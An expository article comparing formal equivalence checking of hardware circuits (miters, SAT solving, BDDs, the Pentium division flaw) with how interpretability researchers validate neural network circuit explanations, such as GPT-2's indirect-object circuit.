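# Hardware equivalence checking as a model for validating neural network circuit explanations

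## Two kinds of circuit and two ways of checking a claim about them

Chip designers use equivalence checking to prove that two descriptions of a digital circuit compute the same function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, try to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behavior. Both groups make claims of the form "this circuit computes that function", but they support those claims in very different ways.

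A chip team has a specification, which describes what the circuit should compute, and an implementation, typically a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires that connect them. A successful equivalence check either proves that the two give the same output on every permitted input or finds a counterexample, a specific input on which they differ. Equivalence checking is ordinary industrial practice. *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking*, by Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues at the chip company AMD and the design-software company Mentor, describes it as a critical step in circuit design.

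Interpretability researchers usually report a score instead. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) attributes a language model's prediction of the word "eat" to 11 neurons. Setting every other neuron to zero left the word with 95% of its original probability, while setting the 11 neurons to zero reduced it to 20% of the original. This is decent evidence that the 11 neurons matter, but no chip team would approve a design on such evidence.

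### What "circuit" means in each field

*Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a netlist as a directed graph without loops, in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1 and every gate computes a fixed logical function of its inputs. *Formal Equivalence Checking* (Abraham, 2020), a lecture at the University of Texas, gives the example of a multiplexer, a switch with three input bits, s, d0 and d1. Its specification is one line of code that outputs d1 if s is 1 and d0 otherwise. A designer can build it by combining s with d1 in one AND gate and the inverse of s with d0 in another, then joining the two results with an OR gate. There are eight possible inputs, so anyone can write them all out and confirm that the gates match the specification.

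The word "circuit" has a looser meaning in neural network research. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early essay on image-recognition networks, defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning some of its internal features and the weighted connections between them. More recent work on language models tends to use larger building blocks and a definition tied to performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers "a substantial fraction" of the full model's performance on a task, so the definition itself allows for approximation.

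Another difference causes more trouble. A netlist is the whole design, whereas a neural circuit is a part that somebody has selected from a network, the rest of which is still running. To find out what the part does alone, a researcher has to choose how to handle the rest of the network, and the result depends on that choice. Even a well-chosen neural circuit is only a list of components. It becomes an explanation when the researcher states the algorithm those components carry out, and that statement is the closest thing interpretability has to a specification.

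### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every later layer adds its output to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing and all the layers exchange information through it. While a wire in a netlist carries one bit, the residual stream carries hundreds of real numbers at each token position in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

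Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from an earlier name in a sentence to the position where the model must produce the next word. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and independently. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, and the units inside it are usually called neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 144 attention heads.

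The transformer converts its final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Researchers often compare two candidate tokens by subtracting one logit from the other. If the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is positive, "Paris" is more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with this difference, so a difference of 2 makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as probable as "Rome".

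### Ablation and patching

Researchers use ablation to test whether a component matters. They replace its activation, the output it produces on a given input, and see what happens to the model's answer. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input. Researchers usually call the last method activation patching.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the technique with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", as a baseline. In a third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably carries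 information about the landmark.

Most patches have a partial effect. Suppose the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda's normalization divides the improvement by the whole gap:

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

Restoring this one component recovers three quarters of the behavior. Percentages in interpretability papers often come from calculations like this. To test a whole neural circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it at once and measure how much of the behavior remains, as in the example of the 11 neurons. The resulting score measures faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior.

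Patching results are easy to misread because they depend on how a component is connected to others, which the researcher doesn't yet know. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a component C that produces the right output only if components A and B are both correct, like an AND gate. Restoring A in the corrupted run changes nothing because B is still wrong, so A looks irrelevant, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks the output. If C needs only one of the two, like an OR gate, restoring A is enough to repair the output, while corrupting A does no damage because B is still correct. Real models have structures like the OR gate. In GPT-2, some attention heads take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally do the job.

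The choice of replacement also matters. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT* that switching from one kind of ablation to another can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. The prompts limit what a patch can reveal. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum still leaves a city as the answer, so patching will not reveal a component that deals only with that fact. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claim about the model's behavior outside the prompts used.

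### Every input, or inputs on average

Let f be the specification, g the implementation and D the declared domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers. A universal claim is that f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. A weaker, average claim is that, for inputs sampled from a particular distribution over D, f and g agree with probability at least 1 − ε, or their outputs differ by at most ε on average.

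The multiplexer shows how much these differ. Suppose a designer mistakenly connects d0 straight to the OR gate without first combining it with the inverse of s. The circuit still gives the right output on seven of the eight inputs. It fails only when s = 1, d1 = 0 and d0 = 1, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. It is therefore true, as an average claim, that the netlist agrees with its specification on 87.5% of inputs, and that figure would look fairly good in an interpretability paper. But the universal claim that the netlist agrees with its specification on every input is false, because the one failing input is a counterexample.

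With larger designs nobody can write out the table. A block that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a tester who ran a billion of them per second would need more than 580 years. Random testing is the obvious alternative. But consider a fault that affects one input in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests include at least one failing input is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

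or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the tester sees a perfect record. It takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault, and on the adder it would affect some 18 trillion inputs.

Passing all 10,000 tests still gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the tests resemble the inputs that will matter in use. Interpretability samples are often much smaller. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared each circuit's answers with the full model's on 100 held-out prompts per task. Complete agreement on 100 independent prompts would only support a failure rate below about 3%, and that bound would not cover prompts chosen to make the model misbehave.

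The kind of claim is separate from the kind of evidence, though people often confuse the two. Testing can prove a universal claim if the domain is small enough to check every input, as with the multiplexer. An average claim can also be proved, for instance that a network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number. Hardware engineers have a practical way to prove universal claims over domains far too large to enumerate. They use a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample by logical reasoning and can establish that none exists.

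Proving equivalence isn't always feasible. Chen and colleagues report that modern solvers could not prove two 16-bit multipliers equivalent on their middle output bit within 12 hours, although a more specialized method took 4 minutes. A test run that stops early still gives an estimate, but a proof attempt that runs out of time establishes nothing about the inputs it has not settled. Neural networks reach this limit sooner. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way of finding neural circuits with provable guarantees, but how widely it can be applied depends on verification tools that remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

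According to *Boolean Equivalence Checker*, a page of University of Cambridge lecture notes, hardware engineers normally care about only a subset of input combinations. They write constraints to exclude the rest, so a claim about "every input" covers only the inputs the constraints allow. A wrong constraint can exclude an input that does occur. *Exhaustive Equivalence Checking on AMD's Next Generation Microprocessor Core* cautions that the quality of the whole check is in doubt unless someone verifies the constraints too.

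### Which comes first

Hardware designers start with the specification, a code-like description of the chip's behavior at what is called register-transfer level (RTL). Software then derives the netlist from it. Comparing the two is the most common use of formal equivalence checking, according to *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014). Engineers repeat the comparison later in a project, especially after someone edits the netlist by hand. When the check fails, they normally fix the netlist, because they treat the RTL as correct. If the RTL contains a mistake, a matching netlist contains it too, and the check passes.

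In interpretability, by contrast, the network comes first, and researchers infer a specification from it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design the training process, but the network learns its capabilities through training, usually without anyone understanding the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues compare the work to reverse engineering a compiled program back into readable source code. This comparison may understate the difficulty, since somebody once wrote the program's source code. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards and probably nobody would have written down as the specification in advance.

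Because of this reversal, when an explanation and a network disagree, the explanation is wrong, even if it gives the better answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences with the right person's name. The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956, yet it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. On most of the others it gave the correct name, which would be right for a chip but is a failure in an account of what GPT-2 does. The model gets fewer than 1% of such prompts wrong (225 out of 26,000 in one of their test sets), so a circuit can miss most of the errors with little effect on its average score.

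Researchers also write the specification by looking at the same network they will check it against, so they can adjust it until it fits the prompts they happen to have. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions, and they complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. There may not be a single right answer. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models and found that structurally different circuits for the same model could do the same job about equally well. A chip designer can accept any netlist that matches the specification, but an interpretability researcher wants to know which mechanism the network uses, and matching outputs isn't enough to determine that.

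Hardware engineers do sometimes work backwards from a finished circuit to its design. *ReVEAL* (2025) presents a tool that takes a heavily optimized multiplier netlist, infers which standard architecture its designers started from, and selects a matching template that engineers have already verified. A solver then checks the netlist against the template on every input. If the tool infers the wrong architecture, the proof may take far longer or never finish, but a sound solver will still not pass a faulty multiplier.

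## An adder: how hardware equivalence checking works

A full adder handles one column of a binary addition. Its inputs are one digit from each number, a and b, and the carry c from the column to the right. It outputs a sum bit, which stays in the column, and a carry bit, which goes to the next one. The carry should be 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1, so its specification is the majority function:

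m = ab OR ac OR bc

where ab means "a AND b". Designers often build the carry differently. The sum bit already needs a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and the carry can reuse that signal:

n = ab OR c(a XOR b)

An eight-row truth table would show whether m and n always agree. Equivalence checkers use methods that don't need the table, and this example is small enough to follow every step of those methods.

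### The miter

The checker feeds the same a, b and c to both circuits and joins their outputs, m and n, with an XOR gate, whose output y is 1 exactly when m and n differ. The circuits are equivalent if no input makes y equal 1. The combined circuit is called a miter, and researchers have since adapted the construction to neural networks. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, guesses that the name comes from how a drawing of two circuits converging on a gate resembles a bishop's hat.

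To put that question to a SAT solver, the checker gives every wire a variable and describes every gate with clauses. A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The AND gate p = ab needs three: "p is 0 or a is 1", "p is 0 or b is 1", and "p is 1 or a is 0 or b is 0". Together they allow only the values of p that the gate would really output. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the whole miter looks like this:

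| Part of the miter | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p = a AND b | (¬p ∨ a), (¬p ∨ b), (p ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) |
| x = a XOR b | (¬x ∨ a ∨ b), (¬x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (x ∨ ¬a ∨ b), (x ∨ a ∨ ¬b) |
| q = c AND x | (¬q ∨ c), (¬q ∨ x), (q ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬x) |
| n = p OR q | (n ∨ ¬p), (n ∨ ¬q), (¬n ∨ p ∨ q) |
| m = majority of a, b, c | (m ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (m ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬c), (m ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c), (¬m ∨ a ∨ b), (¬m ∨ a ∨ c), (¬m ∨ b ∨ c) |
| y = m XOR n | (¬y ∨ m ∨ n), (¬y ∨ ¬m ∨ ¬n), (y ∨ ¬m ∨ n), (y ∨ m ∨ ¬n) |
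| The outputs differ | (y) |

The solver looks for values of the nine variables that satisfy all 24 clauses. Since y must be 1, there are two cases to try.

Suppose m is 1 and n is 0. Then p and q are both 0. Because p is 0, a and b are not both 1, so the majority must consist of c and one of the other two. But then x and c are both 1, so q is 1, a contradiction.

Suppose instead that m is 0 and n is 1. Then p or q is 1. If p is 1, a and b are both 1, so the majority is 1. If q is 1, c and one of a and b are 1, so the majority is 1. Both cases contradict m = 0, so the clauses are unsatisfiable.

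The lack of a solution proves that the circuits are equivalent for every input. Any choice of a, b and c fixes every other wire, so it corresponds to exactly one assignment that satisfies the 23 clauses describing the gates. If the circuits differed on some input, the assignment for that input would also satisfy the last clause, making it a solution. The proof doesn't require trying the combinations of a, b and c one at a time, which is why the same approach can work for 128-bit inputs.

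A solver does this mechanically with a rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or z" and "B or not z". If it derives an empty clause, the original clauses contradict each other. The solver can also write its derived clauses to a log, as the solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) do, so that a separate program can check the result and nobody has to trust the solver.

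If a designer types AND where the XOR should be, the carry becomes ab OR c(ab). The second term has no effect, since it can be 1 only when ab is already 1. This time the solver finds a solution, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The majority is 1 but the circuit outputs 0, so a full adder with this carry would compute 1 + 0 + 1 = 0. An engineer can trace those three bits through the gates to find the mistake. The circuit also fails on a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, but one counterexample is enough to show that it is wrong.

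If the designer had typed OR instead, the check would have passed. OR and XOR differ only when a and b are both 1, and in that case the ab term already sets the carry to 1. So a pass guarantees that the circuit computes the right function, but doesn't show which gates compute it.

### Two 64-bit adders

The simplest 64-bit adder is a row of 64 full adders, each sending its carry to the next. Engineers call it a ripple-carry adder. It is slow, because the last column may have to wait for a carry that started in the first. A carry-lookahead adder works out carries in parallel. Column i generates a carry if gᵢ = aᵢbᵢ is 1, and passes on an incoming carry if pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ is 1. The first two carries are then:

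c₁ = g₀ OR p₀c₀

c₂ = g₁ OR p₁g₀ OR p₁p₀c₀

The second formula doesn't need c₁, so the circuit can compute both at once, at the price of more gates.

There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to test one by one. The miter grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. It needs one XOR gate for each of the 64 sum bits, one for the final carry, and an OR gate to combine their outputs.

One way to check whether two circuits are equivalent is to use a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart that branches on the value of one input at a time, always in the same order, and ends at 0 or 1. Software merges identical parts of the chart and deletes any branch point that makes no difference to the result. For a given order of inputs, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two circuits are equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical. Both formulas for the carry reduce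 to the same diagram with four branch points, while the broken one reduces to a diagram with two. Bryant (1996) states in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* that BDDs readily show that a carry-lookahead adder matches a ripple-carry adder.

The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions. An eight-input function in Abraham's lecture needs 8 questions in one order and 30 in another. For an adder, the best order goes column by column. If all the questions about the first number come before any about the second, the diagram needs a separate branch for each of the first number's 2⁶⁴ values. Chen and colleagues write that BDDs were the prevalent method until about 2000, when SAT solvers began to displace them because BDDs for large arithmetic circuits ran out of memory.

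SAT-based checkers also replace one hard proof about the whole miter with a long series of easy ones, a technique called SAT sweeping that most current checkers rely on. The two adders share some internal signals, such as the carry into column 10. Once the solver has proved that this carry is the same in both designs, the checker merges the two wires into one. Proving that the carries into column 11 match then involves only one more column of logic.

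The checker finds pairs of wires that might be equal by running random inputs through the miter and noting which wires always have the same value. On one industrial circuit, Chen and colleagues ran about a million random inputs in under a tenth of a second and found 113 candidate pairs, or 48 after removing repeated structures. The simulation will probably miss a difference that appears only on a rare input, but the solver will then fail to prove the two wires equal, and the checker won't merge them.

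Real chips also contain registers, which store bits from one clock tick to the next. If both designs have the same registers, the checker pairs them and treats each register's output as an input to the logic that follows, and each register's input as an output of the logic before it. This splits each design into loop-free pieces, and the checker builds a miter for each corresponding pair. If the paired registers start with equal values and every pair of pieces is equivalent, then given the same inputs, the two designs' registers and outputs match at every later tick.

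Engineers sometimes have to help the checker pair registers. In Abraham's example, an optimizer stores the inverse of a bit, and the engineer has to tell the checker about the inversion. If a designer moves logic from one side of a register to the other, the registers no longer correspond at all, and the team may need a more general method that follows the design across several clock ticks.

Engineers can also split a large block at an ordinary wire, called a cut point. The checker proves that the wire matches in both designs and from then on treats it as a free input. This discards any relationship between the cut wires, so the checker may report differences that can't occur. Suppose someone builds the carry as ab XOR c(a XOR b), with XOR in place of the final OR, which is correct because the two terms are never both 1. If the checker cuts at p = ab and x = a XOR b, it will try p = 1, x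 = 1, c = 1 and report a difference, although no a and b could produce those values. The engineer then has to move the cut, or prove that p and x are never both 1 and add that as a rule. These false alarms waste time, but they don't let a faulty circuit through.

### Why multipliers remain hard

A 64-bit multiplier produces 4,096 one-bit products, one for every pair of digits, and can add them up in many different orders. Two designs that use different orders may have few intermediate sums in common, which leaves sweeping little to merge. Long (2017), in *Reasoning about High-Level Constructs in Hardware/Software Formal Verification*, shows how easily this happens even when one factor is fixed. A circuit can multiply x by 151 as 128x + 16x + 4x + 2x + x or as 128x + 32x − 8x − x, and most of the partial totals differ even though the results are always equal.

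Sums also contain long chains of XOR gates, which are hard for SAT solvers. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the solver can deduce the output immediately, but for an XOR gate it needs every input. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* that a solver must therefore fix almost all the inputs of an XOR chain before it can deduce anything.

A larger pair of circuits can be much faster to check than a smaller one. Among Chen and colleagues' 48 pairs, the solver finished one with 4,280 gates and 96 inputs in under a hundredth of a second, but after an hour it had not finished another with only 950 gates and 28 inputs.

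For the second kind they use exact probability-based simulation, which assigns each input a probability of being 1 and calculates the probability that the output is 1. With three inputs the values are 1/3, 1/5 and 1/17, which give 23/255 for the majority function and 17/255 for the broken carry. These values guarantee that different functions get different results. The result is a compact form of the truth table, because its numerator has one binary digit for every possible combination of input values. The method solved the 950-gate pair in 3 seconds, but each extra input doubles the memory, and it solved none of the pairs with more than 36 inputs.

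General progress in SAT solving has not helped much. Liew cites an evaluation on multiplier benchmarks from the 2025 SAT Competition in which Kissat, a leading modern solver, did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* reports that none of three solvers tailored to equivalence checking solved any of the six validation problems.

In October 2026 Liew proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Take the miter for (xy)z = x(yz) with n-bit numbers and standard multipliers. Any proof by resolution that this miter is unsatisfiable has at least

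2^Ω((n/log n)^(1/4))

steps, where Ω hides a constant factor. Modern SAT solvers in effect build resolution proofs, so a cleverer search can't get around this. The theorem is about that identity, though, and doesn't cover every comparison of two multipliers. For xy = yx, shorter proofs do exist, with a length of at most around n⁶ log n. For 64-bit numbers that is still hundreds of billions of steps, and in experiments solvers have failed to find such proofs even with a lot of guidance.

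Algebra offers a way out, because it treats the output as a number instead of a collection of bits. Each gate becomes a polynomial: a AND b is ab, a XOR b is a + b − 2ab, and a OR b is a + b − ab. A full adder with carry n and sum bit s is correct if

2n + s − (a + b + c) = 0

for all inputs. The checker replaces each output with the polynomial for its gate and works back towards the inputs. With x = a + b − 2ab, the correct carry is ab + cx and the sum bit is x + c − 2cx. Substituting gives

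2ab + 2cx + x + c − 2cx − a − b − c = 0

and everything cancels. With the broken carry, −2cx is left over. At a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 this equals −2, which is the value of the missing carry.

Even in this small example, the polynomial for the OR gate also contains the product of ab and cx, and the checker has to detect that this product is always 0. In a multiplier, such terms can accumulate until they fill the memory. *Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) runs several strategies in parallel to control these terms, and it verified all 310 of the 64-bit multipliers in its benchmark. After standard optimization software had rearranged the gates, it verified 277 or 222 of them, depending on the software. AMulet, an older checker, verified 243 of the original multipliers, then 23 and 7 after the same rearrangements. Adders are easy by comparison, and Arisca verified one for 256-bit numbers in 15 milliseconds.

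### Recent tools

Several tools from 2026 change the problem before it reaches the solver. Zhu, Shi and colleagues regroup the gates on both sides of the miter into small lookup tables, choosing the groups so that matching signals stay visible. With Kissat, this cut the average solving time by 91%, counting each timeout as twice the time limit, but the number of problems solved rose only from 1,729 to 1,731. The gain for Kissat was therefore mostly speed on problems it could already solve. The number of problems solved rose more for weaker solvers.

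Checkers now accept a wider range of specifications too. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a tool that can compare a program in C++ or PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks, with a hardware design. In one test it proved that a C++ bubble sort and a hardware design using a different sorting method give the same result for any eight 8-bit numbers. In another it compared a small PyTorch calculation with a netlist. It correctly found that they matched on 8-bit outputs, but when the team widened the outputs to 32 bits, the solver found a counterexample caused by a difference in precision.

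AI systems have begun to supply the guesses. *RTLREX* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model reads a netlist and tries to recover the higher-level code behind it. If a direct check is inconclusive, the model suggests intermediate expressions that might match internal signals, and separate proofs test each suggestion. If the result is still inconclusive, the tool reports "unknown". A wrong guess from the model only wastes computing time, as does a wrong guess from the random inputs in SAT sweeping.

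### Inputs that don't matter

A chip team can restrict a check in two ways. Constraints exclude inputs that should never occur, for instance by holding a test-mode pin at 0. Don't-cares allow an input but accept any output for it. Abraham's example is a two-input specification that requires 0 for 00 and 1 for 01 and 10, but gives no value for 11. The synthesis software may then use an OR gate or an XOR gate, whichever takes fewer resources. Either netlist matches the specification, but the two don't match each other because they give different outputs for 11.

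A don't-care allows any output on particular inputs, whereas the tolerance of an inexact adder allows only small errors. Only the specification may contain don't-cares, because they mark outputs that the designer left open, and the finished gates will always output something. If a netlist could contain don't-cares, one made entirely of them would match every specification. Equivalence checkers therefore treat a don't-care in the netlist as an error.

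### How a faulty design can pass

Abraham warns that checkers have passed real designs that were not equivalent. This can happen even when the solver works correctly. These errors are expensive because a project usually moves on after a passed check, and a mistake that reaches manufacturing may require remaking the chip.

In the extreme case, the constraints contradict each other. Suppose a block's inputs a and b are always opposites, and an engineer correctly adds that constraint. Someone else then adds a constraint that makes them equal. No input satisfies both, so the miter is unsatisfiable whatever gates it contains, and even the broken carry gets what is called a vacuous pass. An engineer can catch this by deleting the clause that requires the outputs to differ and running the solver again. The solver should now find an input easily, and if it can't, the constraints exclude every input.

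A single wrong constraint is harder to spot. If the engineer only requires a and b to be equal, plenty of legal inputs remain, and the broken carry equals the majority on all of them. The safeguard doesn't detect the mistake. The constraint excludes both failing inputs, so someone has to establish separately that the excluded inputs never occur.

Checkers can also skip parts of a design. Engineers often mark a block as a black box because it is analog, comes from another company or contains a multiplier that the solver can't handle. The checker then compares the signals going into the block and the logic that uses its outputs, but ignores its contents. This is reasonable if another team or tool checks the contents, but errors inside the block can be missed if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked it.

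Similarly, a checker may ignore "unreachable" registers, which seem unable to affect any output. This is logically sound at the time, but engineers may later connect spare cells or the chains of registers used for factory testing, and an ignored register can then affect an output.

Equivalence checking can also miss errors because parts of the standard for Verilog, a common hardware description language, are ambiguous. If the synthesis software and the checker interpret the code in the same wrong way, the check can pass a netlist that doesn't do what the designer meant. Abraham suggests using tools from different vendors, though he admits that cost may rule it out. He also mentions a real design in which someone had declared an input as an output, and people caught the mistake only in a late inspection.

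Checkers also have ordinary bugs. Li and colleagues found that one rival tool rejected correct multipliers, and that AMulet occasionally corrupted the circuit it was checking when it swapped in a simpler adder.

### What equivalence leaves out

Even a flawless check covers only the logic, not timing or the physical device. A ripple-carry adder can match its specification and still be too slow for the chip's clock. Some of Intel's early 386 processors had correct logic but gave wrong results for 32-bit multiplication at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds, because the layout left too little electrical margin.

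The specification may also be wrong, and Intel's Pentium processor is the famous case. In 1994 users learned that it sometimes divided incorrectly, and Intel eventually spent $475 million on replacing the chips. The Pentium produces a quotient one base-4 digit at a time. At each step it has a remainder p and a divisor d, chooses a digit q between −2 and 2, and calculates the next remainder:

p′ = 4(p − qd)

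The divider chooses each quotient digit q quickly by rounding the remainder p and the divisor d and looking up q in a table with 2,048 entries. Later digits can correct a slightly wrong choice if the remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. When p is near the upper limit, choosing q = 2 gives a new remainder of about 8d/3, which is still allowed, but choosing q = 0 gives about 32d/3, which no later digit can correct. Five entries near this limit contained 0 when they should have contained 2.

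About one random division in nine billion reaches one of those entries, so a billion random tests would have had roughly a 10% chance of finding the fault.

Accounts of how the entries went missing differ. In Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, Sharangpani and Barton (1994) blamed a script that dropped a few entries while copying the finished table into the chip design. Halfhill (1995), in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug*, repeated this and added that nobody had checked the copy. Mike Barton, an Intel manager, wrote in to call the article the most accurate he had seen, but he presumably co-wrote the white paper, so his letter is hardly independent confirmation.

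Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, reached a different conclusion by photographing the chip under a microscope and reconstructing the table from its transistors. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of which no division ever uses. All 16 lie along one edge of the table, exactly where they would be if someone had drawn the boundary of the "2" region an eighth of a unit too low. A copying error is unlikely to produce that pattern. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was really the program that generated the table, and that its formula was wrong. He also considers a third explanation, from the Intel engineer Robert Colwell, in which a late attempt to shrink the table relied on a faulty proof. In Colwell's account, the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, but the 486 had no such table.

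Shirriff's explanation fits the physical evidence best, although the original program isn't available to confirm it. If Intel's account is right, equivalence checking would have exposed the fault by comparing the chip's 2,048 entries with the original table. If Shirriff is right, the comparison would have passed because the original table was wrong too. The Pentium had a built-in test of this sort, which read the whole table and computed a checksum, but it missed the fault because the table contained exactly what Intel had intended.

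Catching the error wherever it entered requires a specification of division itself. Bryant wrote one for a single step. If the remainder starts within the limits, the next remainder must equal 4(p − qd) and also be within the limits. He turned this rule into a checking circuit of about 4,300 gates and used BDDs to compare it with a divider step of about 1,100 gates, for every legal remainder and divisor. The check passed with a correct table and failed with the five bad entries, taking around 10 minutes either way on a workstation of the time.

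Bryant worked from an outside engineer's reconstruction of the divider, and he left out rounding and exponents. Edelman (1996), who analyzed the mathematics of the flaw, thought it unclear whether the method would work directly on the Pentium. Bryant also used his rule in reverse to calculate which digits each entry could safely contain. Any digit was acceptable beyond the upper limit, and Intel's corrected chip filled all the unused entries there with 2, which removed the troublesome boundary and made the table circuit about a third smaller.

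## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: faithfulness as an average score

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task, which it calls indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". By 2024 this was the most studied circuit in any language model, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), so it has an unusually long record of tests.

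Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of them, the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the other person's name a higher logit than the subject's 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues claimed that the 26 heads implement a simple procedure that solves the task: list the names in the sentence, cross out the one that appears twice, and answer with the one left over.

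### The proposed mechanism

The heads fall into seven groups. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before and where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", store the information that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that stored information to detect the repetition by a second route |
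| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Read the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along chosen routes to later components. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. They then tested individual roles. For example, to check that name movers copy names, they passed names directly through each head's weights. For name movers, the right name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

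When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads had started doing the same job.

The original account had gaps. The experiments left the MLP layers running normally, although the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are disabled. The team also didn't know why a model would have heads that work against the right answer, but speculated that these heads hedge against confident mistakes.

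### Three criteria

Let M be the full model and C a circuit in it. Let F(C) be the average logit of the correct name minus that of the subject when C runs normally and every attention head outside it is ablated. Ablation replaces a head's output with its average over prompts that have the same grammar but three different names, so no name is repeated, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

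**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 3.10, a gap of 0.46. The circuit therefore achieved

3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 0.87

or 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and some others, had a gap of only 0.1, which was better than the full circuit's, even though the team knew that some of the omitted heads could affect the answer.

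**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit's heads,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where "\ K" means "with K ablated". If K is the three name movers, the full model still has its backups, but the smaller circuit doesn't, and the difference exposes what is missing.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team couldn't test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps for the full circuit. But a search that added heads to K one at a time, choosing each to widen the gap, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09. That is nearly as large as the model's logit difference, so the circuit isn't complete by this definition.

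**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. There must be some set K of other heads for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. Choosing K lets a researcher disable the name movers first, for instance, before testing whether a backup head does anything. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar. Proving that a circuit contains nothing superfluous takes formal verification, which researchers have applied to image classifiers.

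### How an average can hide the individual prompts

Suppose there are only two prompts and the model's logit difference is 3.56 on both. A circuit with logit differences of 7.0 on the first and −0.8 on the second averages 3.10, which gives the published faithfulness of 87%. But the circuit's logit difference is nearly twice the model's on the first prompt, and the circuit gives the wrong name on the second.

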